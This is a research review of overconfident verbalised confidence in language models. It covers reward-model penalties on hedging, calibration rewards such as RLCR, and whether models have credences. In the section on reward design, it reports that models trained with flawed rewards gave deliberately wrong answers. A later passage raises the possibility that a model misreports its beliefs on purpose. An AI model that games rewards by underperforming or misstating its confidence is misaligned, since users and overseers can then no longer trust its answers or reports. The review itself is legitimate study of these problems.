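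In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found a different imbalance in Qwen3-4B. In one of their puzzles, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and the text rules out only the white one, so the model should say that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. On such puzzles, the model expressed unwarranted certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

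Researchers identified 20 features, or patterns of activation, that promote uncertain wording. Suppressing these features eliminated correct expressions of uncertainty, whereas suppressing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. The model therefore seems to express certainty by default and to hedge only when a small set of features overrides that default.

Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only one of 241 errors in the numerical ratings. Before this change, the model gave the top rating an average probability of 95% in those rating errors. A model can therefore have a working mechanism for hedging that barely affects its numerical ratings. However, the uncertainty in these puzzles comes from the text, and the model may handle uncertainty about a poorly recalled date differently.

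### Missing, unread or overwritten

The evidence shows that models contain at least some information about their uncertainty. Probes can predict, at least roughly, whether an answer is correct and how much resampled answers vary, sometimes before the model replies. This information may be weak or missing for errors that a model repeats consistently. But Liang and colleagues describe a model with 0.5 billion parameters whose samples agree on a wrong answer to a maths question while its hidden state still indicates uncertainty. Repeated errors in factual recall seem less likely to produce such a signal.

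The idea that models fail to read the available signal explains more of the results, especially the weak overlap between accuracy and stated confidence. But the storage-and-retrieval experiments show that the model does read some information when it states its confidence. The two sets of results are compatible because Miao and Ungar asked models for a rating without an answer, so the models had no answer to assess.

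In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that a model bases its stated confidence on how ready it is to stand by its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then later chose whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In the four models without step-by-step reasoning, confidence ratings chosen from labelled categories predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02. The result for stated confidence also held in the four reasoning models.

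If the model decides by applying a threshold to its confidence, the rating will predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but was nearly unrelated to correctness. This supports the idea of a separate readiness signal, although a single mistaken estimate of correctness might produce both the rating and the decision.

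The case for overwriting is strongest for numerical ratings in small models, where a preference for high numbers can outweigh other signals. It is weaker for hedging in words, since Qwen3-4B hedged correctly in most of the puzzles. Different output formats may therefore need different explanations, even within one model.

The experiments on model internals used fairly small models, so their findings may not extend to larger ones. Confidence-raising components were found in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the near-perpendicular directions in models with 7 or 8 billion. The storage-and-retrieval results cover models with up to 27 billion. Kumaran's tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash covered only behaviour, and the interventions on readiness used Gemma 4 31B. Recent frontier models state their confidence much better on some tasks than these small models do, and nobody has published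 comparable interventions on them.

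## Why training produces overconfident wording, and attempts to correct it

Researchers have proposed several causes for overconfident wording. People rarely hedge in a way that matches a particular model's knowledge, so the model can't learn suitable hedges by copying them. Raters and reward models give hedged replies lower scores, and right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses. A model writing one reply has no access to the other answers it might have given. Each explanation has some experimental support. Most remedies train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, and few train it to match how much the model's sampled answers agree.

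### Text by people who knew the answer

People who write railway histories usually look up a line's opening date and state it without hedging, while people who don't know the date mostly don't write about it. A network trained on such text with log loss learns to spread its probability over 1912, 1913 and 1908, but it also learns that "probably" seldom comes before a date. Its uncertainty then shows in how much its answers vary when resampled, but not in the wording of any single answer. If this is right, a model's wording can be unfaithful to its uncertainty without any fault in training, because the hedges in a document reflect how sure its writer was.

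Models and people find different things difficult, so copying human hedges more closely would not help much. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at multiplying three small numbers.

An older chatbot provides some evidence that imitation alone can produce overconfidence. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, tested BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook model trained to imitate Reddit threads and other conversations, without a reward model. It answered 29% of trivia questions confidently, and only 14% of those answers were right. BlenderBot is a poor guide to current models, though, because it got under 5% of all the questions right and a minimum reply length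 kept it from saying just "I don't know".

The internal activations of the chatbot BlenderBot predicted whether its answers were correct much better than its wording did. Mielke and colleagues used a predictor trained on these activations to decide how confidently BlenderBot should phrase each answer, which greatly improved the match between wording and accuracy.

### Raters and reward models that penalize hedges

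Post-trained models sound more certain than base models, and imitation doesn't explain why. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave exam questions to GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 models at different stages of training, with prompts that mostly asked the models to say how certain they were. The models trained on human preferences (RLHF) used phrases such as "I'm sure" more often than hedges, while the base models and a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on instructions hedged more often.

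To find the source of the change, Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The pattern was much weaker in the human choices used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

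Raters may have disliked hedges because hedged answers tended to be worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine public models, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates hedging from answer quality by adding a hedge to an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. A hedged wrong answer should score at least as well as an unhedged one, but all the reward models scored the unhedged one higher. When the right answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A correction based on a probe for expressed uncertainty reduced the bias in every model. These results are good evidence that reward models penalize hedging itself, but they don't establish how much of an assistant's overconfidence comes from the penalty.

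The penalty on hedges is unfortunate because readers can make good use of them. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer about an obscure capital city or look it up. People relied on the answer about 90% of the time when it was stated plainly or with certainty, and looked it up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. In a 50-round game where hedges always marked wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group, who saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, made the right choice only 86% of the time in the rounds where the wording was reliable.

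### Grading that rewards guesses

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues partly blame grading for such answers. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

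They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth nothing. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should then answer only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \iff p > t$$

The table applies the rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right about the railway station.

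| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The model should answer at the first two thresholds and decline at the others. (The paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to include these thresholds, because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test and keep optimizing for the main scores.

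Right-or-wrong grading is a better explanation for why models guess than for why they sound sure. It penalizes "I don't know", but "1912, about 60% sure" can earn the same point as "1912" alone. Since the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, training on it need not make models state higher confidence.

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model more overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, and asked it for its confidence only in testing. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The final ECE equals the model's error rate, as we would expect if it stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The original model's figures suggest an average stated confidence of about 93%. The increase in confidence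 must be a side effect of the training, perhaps related to the narrowing of the answer distribution.

### The answers a model doesn't see

When a model rates its confidence in the answer "1912", its input contains the question and that answer, but not the four out of ten resampled answers that would have given another year. In earlier experiments, models judged and described their uncertainty better when the prompt included several of their own sampled answers.

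Damani and colleagues looked for a related inconsistency by drawing several replies to each question, averaging the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and adding up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. A model that states 90% confidence whenever it answers 1912, 85% for 1913 and 80% for 1908 has a total of 2.55. Totals were often above 1 on datasets that the models had not trained on. However, when a model assessed the same answer several times, its confidence usually changed little. We would expect this pattern if the model judged each answer in isolation.

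Their calibration training brought the totals close to 1 on HotpotQA, even though the model still had no access to its other answers. A network can apparently learn to account for them, at least on familiar kinds of question. On the unfamiliar datasets, the totals fell but stayed above 1.

### Training on success rates

Lin, Hilton and Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 of its own answers to arithmetic questions. They divided the questions into narrow types, such as additions with a certain number of digits, and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the confidence label for every answer of that type. The labels are crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence label if GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications.

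The training questions involved addition and subtraction. One test set involved multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives the Brier score and then a calibration error similar to ECE, with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
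|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220, 0.164 | 0.155, 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374, 0.337 | 0.104, 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after fine-tuning | 0.337, 0.384 | 0.117, 0.071 |
| Same number for every answer | 0.341, 0.311 | 0.153, 0.085 |

The stated number was clearly the best on questions with several right answers, though it was too low, because these questions were easier for GPT-3 than the training questions. On multiplication and division, it was no better than stating the same number every time. Lin and colleagues describe this as reasonable generalization to both sets, which overstates the result on multiplication and division.

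GPT-3 seems to have needed little new information to state calibrated confidence. With 50 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. A simple formula based on the number of digits and the type of operation did worse than the fine-tuned model on both test sets, but only slightly on the questions with several right answers (a Brier score of 0.297, against 0.290 for the model). Fine-tuning improved calibration, and the improvement partly transferred to new kinds of arithmetic. The training labels came from GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question, not from the spread of its answers to a single question, so the training didn't target faithfulness.

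### Rewarding an accurate report

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains the answer and the stated confidence together. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

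$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so the model scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right. If "1912" has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 90% scores 0.27, and stating 100% scores 0.20.

The highest expected reward for an answer is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it reports its confidence accurately, "1912" has an expected reward of 0.36, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right has only 0.09. The Brier penalty alone would not favor the likelier answer. The best expected score for "1912" would be −0.24, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would get the maximum score of 0.

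Adding a correctness reward doesn't always prevent such deliberate mistakes. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, "1912" would earn $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.07$ at best, so the absurd answer would still earn more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid the problem. Doubling the Brier penalty doesn't, because it makes a deliberate mistake worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. In the paper's experiments, training with flawed rewards led models to get some questions wrong on purpose.

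They also prove that averaging the threshold rule over many values of $t$ gives a reward without this flaw. RLCR is a special case. Suppose a quiz draws $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. Its average score is then

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. A developer who worries more about overconfidence can choose a different density, and the models that Tan, Lin and colleagues trained tended to err in the direction their rewards penalized less.

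The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Damani and colleagues had removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
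| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

RLCR improved calibration and discrimination on both familiar and new tasks with little loss of accuracy, though an ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still high. Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. The model trained only for correctness had ECEs of 0.34 and 0.39, even when the prompt asked for an analysis.

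RLCR targets calibration and may even reduce faithfulness. Suppose a model answers 1912, 1913 and 1908 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are also the chances that each is correct. If it states those chances accurately, its average reward is 0.244. If it always answers "1912" with 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.36. The model that maximizes the reward here therefore has a sample agreement of 1 and a stated confidence of 0.6, which makes it perfectly calibrated but gives it a faithfulness score of only 0.6. The totals near 1 on HotpotQA suggest that stated confidence became more consistent across answers, but they don't show that it matched how often each answer appeared.

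RLCR also trains the model to report its confidence as a number in a separate field. Yu and colleagues note that the method depends on an explicit format for reporting confidence. It does not directly train the model to write "probably 1912" in an ordinary reply.

### Confidence that stays on a few values

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit when they retested RLCR on maths problems with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few high confidence values without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

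They trace the problem to the model's habits before training. Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model actually tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating confidence value $i$, the gradient for that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

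where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating the value and $J$ is the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 60% in the other one. The push towards 60% is then about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated each value half the time.

To correct this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right replies get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average across all the replies is 60%. They then train on equal numbers of replies at each target, and the model learns the reasoning only from right replies. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, this step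 improved calibration and discrimination for RLCR and four similar methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

*CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models that state their confidence before they reason. When developers combined the reward for this early estimate with the other rewards from the start, the estimates narrowed to a few values and stayed there. Training the early estimate first prevented this.

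The retest suggests that RLCR's gain in discrimination depends on the starting model and the task. It doesn't contradict the original result, because Damani and colleagues started from a base model and used questions with missing evidence.

### Hedges that match the samples

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues aimed for faithfulness instead. They sampled ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, they counted how many of the other nine did not contradict it, then used research on how people interpret expressions of confidence to convert that share into a phrase. Another language model added the phrase to the answer, and they trained the original model on the results, without needing an answer key.

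In the railway station example, each "1912" reply matches five of the other nine replies, so it becomes "It is likely that the station opened in 1912". Each "1913" reply matches two of the other nine, so its date is described as "unlikely". The single "1908" reply matches none, so its date is described as "impossible".

The table shows faithfulness scores on PopQA, with every level of sample agreement weighted equally.

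| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for hedges | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The gain carried over to two other sets of short factual questions, where the 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and the spread of its answers changed little. The hedges were nearly as faithful on random samples (0.76) as on greedy answers. A single reply can therefore reflect the spread of answers fairly well without the model seeing its other samples, so training can largely overcome the fourth proposed cause, at least on short questions.

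The scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would get by saying "fifty-fifty" after every answer. The fine-tuned models did vary their hedges, but the average score alone doesn't show how closely those hedges followed the samples.

The wording also became odd. On PopQA, the 13B model described more than half of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sample was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us", which most readers would take as a denial rather than a doubtful answer. When a model's confidence is this low, it should probably decline to answer or list several candidates.

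Eikema and colleagues deliberately separate faithfulness from calibration, so if the model gives the same wrong year ten times, their method trains it to write "It is certain".

### A preregistered failure

In April 2026, Cacioli reported an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, the small model that had stated near-maximum confidence in almost every trivia answer, to state its confidence more accurately. Cacioli fixed the design, analysis and stopping conditions in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most frequent answer and state the target confidence.

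Cacioli calls the targets "self-consistency", but they measure accuracy, so computing them requires an answer key. A model that repeats one wrong answer ten times has perfect sample agreement but a target of 5%. The method is therefore meant to improve calibration and discrimination, unlike Eikema and colleagues' method.

As planned, training used only the questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model mistakes. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment failed by the criteria set in advance.

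Cacioli then ran an unplanned repeat of the training with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the entropy of the first token's probabilities. A control model trained on the same targets in random order scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%.

The rescued model stated either 95% or 5% confidence in nearly every answer, probably because most of the training questions had ten right answers or none. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% confidence and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. The model had learned to separate answers that were more likely to be right from those more likely to be wrong, but it was overconfident by 18 points in the first group and underconfident by 17 in the second. Cacioli didn't measure whether stated confidence matched sample agreement.

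On MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to explain a gain that large. The format of the replies also changed, and the grading program could read only 66 of the control model's 498 replies, so comparison with the control can't show where the gain came from. The rise in AUROC is some evidence of transfer, but it comes from one training run of one small model.

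## Whether resampling measures a degree of belief

Suppose a model answers "1912" in six replies out of ten, stating the year without hedging each time. Saying that the model is 60% sure and misreports its confidence assumes that agreement among samples reveals what the model believes. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether language models have credences and whether methods such as resampling can measure them.

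### Three claims about credences

Their first claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. They argue that "confidence" isn't just shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed *Fight Club*. Nor does it mean any useful number that a researcher can extract and calibrate, because many of these researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model's actual confidence can differ from the number it gives.

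Keeling and Street's second claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside what models say about their own confidence, because models learn to imitate how people talk. Credences might explain abilities such as navigating a simulated environment, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that the model believes the statement. A probe would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

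The third claim is that current techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. For example, a stated confidence is one random draw from several that the model could have produced, so a single report is noisy, though it can still carry information. Keeling and Street suggest that many such reports might together indicate the credence, but collecting them again means resampling the model.

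### The user's settings

If a model has a degree of belief about the railway station, that belief must be encoded in its weights. The distribution of its answers also depends on the temperature and on sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens, both of which the user chooses. The spread of the answers may therefore reflect the user's settings more than the model's degree of belief.

Keeling and Street offer a reply to this objection. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, the samples follow the probabilities that the network learned in training, so these settings are a principled choice and others distort the result. They accept that this solves the problem of distortion, but they still see no mechanism that guarantees that credences appear in the undistorted distribution.

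It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism that would make how often a model gives an answer match how strongly it believes it, because people's answers don't follow this pattern. Someone who is 60% sure of 1912 and 30% sure of 1913 would probably say "1912" every time a quizmaster asked, and it would be wrong to infer from those answers that they were 100% sure.

### From tokens to a proposition

Researchers can also try to derive a credence directly from token probabilities. Suppose the question is "Did the station open in 1912?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.20, and irrelevant tokens 0.10. Keeling and Street consider three principles for turning these probabilities into a credence.

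| Principle | Credence in 1912 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.40 | Leaves out "Sure", which means the same |
| Additive: the total for "Yes" and its equivalents | 0.50 | Irrelevant tokens take some of the probability, so the totals for yes and no add up to only 0.70 |
| Normalised: the total for yes, divided by the total for yes and no | 0.71 | Leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim |

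In symbols, the normalised principle is

$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{Yes}} p(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in \text{Yes}} p(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in \text{No}} p(t \mid s_X)}$$

where $s_X$ is a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny $X$. The principle ignores a token such as "triangle" because it expresses no attitude to the claim. By the same reasoning, it should count "probably" and "unlikely". But such a word involves two numbers, the probability that the model writes it and the probability that it conveys, and there is no obvious way to combine them. The result may also change if the question becomes "Is it true that the station opened in 1912?", and nothing makes one wording the right one.

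A month earlier, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had defended essentially the normalised principle in *Are language models rational?* (2024), and had given a reason for leaving out hedges. They treat "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's own state. They consider whether a model's hedges match its credence to be a separate question about its rationality, and that question would be harder to ask if the hedges helped to define the credence.

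That is a good reason to keep the two separate, but leaving out hedged replies can give absurd results. A model that answers "Yes" 10% of the time and "Probably not" 90% of the time would have a credence of 1 in "Yes", because only its "Yes" answers would count. An experimenter could avoid this by forcing the model to choose between yes and no. Hofweber and colleagues consider this option but prefer a definition that applies to any model without changing it or the prompt.

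Resampling an open question has similar problems. Grouping "1912" with "It opened in 1912" applies the additive principle to years, and discarding refusals is a way of normalising. The experimenter must still decide how to treat "in the 1910s" and "probably 1912".

### Whether calibration supplies the missing mechanism

There seems to be no direct published reply to the argument about resampling. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), by Keeling, Street and two co-authors, addresses the wider debate over whether models have mental lives, and examines arguments that try to debunk the idea that they do.

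The closest candidate for the missing mechanism is the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which training with log loss makes the share of samples that give the most common answer match how often that answer is right. This supports sampling base models at a temperature of 1, since the match holds only in that case. But matching accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a number to be a credence. A person who feels 90% sure and is right half the time still has a credence of 90%. And a printed table of how often guesses about railway dates are right would be perfectly calibrated, though it has no beliefs.

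One part of the theory comes closer to what Keeling and Street ask for, because it requires the network to have an estimate of its answer distribution before it writes. That estimate would be an internal state connected to the spread of answers, but an estimate of what the model will say isn't a degree of belief about the station.

The case for a temperature of 1 is weaker for post-trained models. Keeling and Street defend that setting because training corrected the network's predictions at it, but later training often serves other goals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that a temperature of 4.1 gave the best calibration for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. An answer with a single rival and a probability of 95% at a temperature of 1 would drop to 67% at 4.1. But a temperature of 4.1 is no better for reading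 off credences, because the researchers chose it using an answer key, and a model's credences could be overconfident.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) rejects the comparison between wording and sample agreement more directly. It distinguishes the probability that an answer is correct from the probability with which a model should output it. If training rewards the best guess, the model should output that guess with a higher probability than its chance of being correct, as with the quiz contestant. Calibration rewards can encourage a model to always answer "1912, about 60% sure", and the model would then be reporting its credence accurately.

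The research since 2024 therefore gives good reason to use the answer distribution to predict errors, especially in base models, but no comparable reason to treat it as a set of degrees of belief.

### Credences as inner states

Keeling and Street distinguish two accounts of credence. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour, while behaviourists hold that they are constructs derived from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street think researchers have the mentalist account in mind, because researchers hope to learn about a model's processing and seldom cite consistent choices as evidence.

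For a mentalist, the best evidence would be a state inside the network that affects answers, stated confidence and decisions as a degree of belief should. Probes can find information about uncertainty, but they don't show that it has these effects. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues looked for such effects in decisions about whether to answer. Four models answered 1,000 four-option questions, then saw them again and could abstain. When the rescaled probability of GPT-4o's first answer was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. The difficulty of the question added little to the prediction. Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, although it was worse than the rescaled probability at picking out right answers.

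In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the token-based measure and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Once the hidden state was taken into account, each measure added almost nothing to predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures imperfectly reflect a richer internal state. If they are right, a mismatch between the two is not evidence that the stated confidence is the wrong one. But these results are correlations, and in the earlier intervention experiments on the same model, changing the hidden state just before the answer did not affect stated confidence.

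They also tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma. Its abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. However, the steering vector may have simply encouraged answering, because they built it by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which the preference was weak. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from the abstention option to the answers, but Gemma always chose the most probable option, so that shift is nearly the same as the decision itself. An effect on other behaviour, such as betting or looking up the date, would be stronger evidence of a general state of confidence.

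An inner state might also have more than one dimension. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a belief holds up when combined with other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve. It uses calibrated probes because answers to prompts can change with the wording. A belief's probability predicted only part of its stability. Two models might each give "1912" a probability of 0.6, but only one might abandon that date after reading about a construction delay. Sampling ten answers to a single prompt couldn't reveal this difference.

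### Credences read off from choices

On the behaviourist account, an agent's credence is the probability that explains its choices. Suppose a model would rather receive a prize if the station opened in 1912 than have a 50% chance of the same prize, but would rather have a 70% chance than either. Its credence that the station opened in 1912 is then between 50% and 70%, however often it answers "1912" when resampled. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility with a unique set of credences.

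Language models often don't choose in the required way. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores zero. A model that maximizes its expected score should answer only if its credence is above a threshold, as under the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The threshold here is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalty. Taken literally, their choices imply near-certainty on some very hard questions, but GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of only 51% on the hardest set when penalties were at least 10.

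A more plausible explanation is that the models habitually answer regardless of the penalty. Wang and colleagues found that applying the threshold to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence would have raised the model's normalized score from −0.688 to −0.004. This is weak evidence that the stated confidence is the model's degree of belief, since a model that always abstained would have scored 0.

A model's choices also depend on how the experimenter words the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often when they raised the threshold, but Gemma hardly responded to the prompt, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. If a model's choices vary this much with the wording, no single set of credences can explain them all. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used other measures,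 including whether models kept their answers, and concluded that the models had no internally coherent sense of confidence.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests that don't assume a model's preferences in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, then asked for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. If the stated probability is the model's belief, the diagnosis should provide no information about whether the patient has the condition beyond what the stated probability provides. As the probability rises, the model's choices should also shift towards actions that suit a patient who has the condition.

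All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first test, but most failures were small. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced prediction error by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In four combinations it didn't reduce the error. Only one combination clearly failed the second test. Yamin and colleagues caution that a model passing both tests merely behaves like an agent with the stated belief, and could still be misreporting on purpose.

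*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also found that stated probabilities can be good summaries of behaviour. It inferred a hidden "belief" from many of a model's responses to each case and used that belief to predict other responses. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, but did much worse for weak ones.

On the choice-based account, stated confidence may be a better candidate for a model's credence than token probabilities. In Kumaran's study of whether models stand by their answers, the stronger of two stated ratings typically accounted for 34% of the explained variation in that decision on its own, compared with 11% for token probabilities. Token probabilities were far more informative about whether the answers were correct.

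An answer is itself a choice, so a behaviourist needs to know how the model chooses before inferring a credence from its answers. One of the rules that Yamin and colleagues allow is the softmax. If a right answer is worth $\beta$ to the model and a wrong one is worth nothing, the probability of giving answer $a$ is

$$q_a = \frac{e^{\beta p_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta p_b}}$$

where $p_a$ is the model's credence in that answer. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model answers "1912" 43% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 10. The sample agreement changes although the belief is the same.

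### Which models could have credences

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state whose purpose is to be true. The internal states of a base model serve to predict text, including false text, so they aren't beliefs even if they represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthfulness can turn these states into beliefs by making truth their purpose. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can reward only what they think is true.

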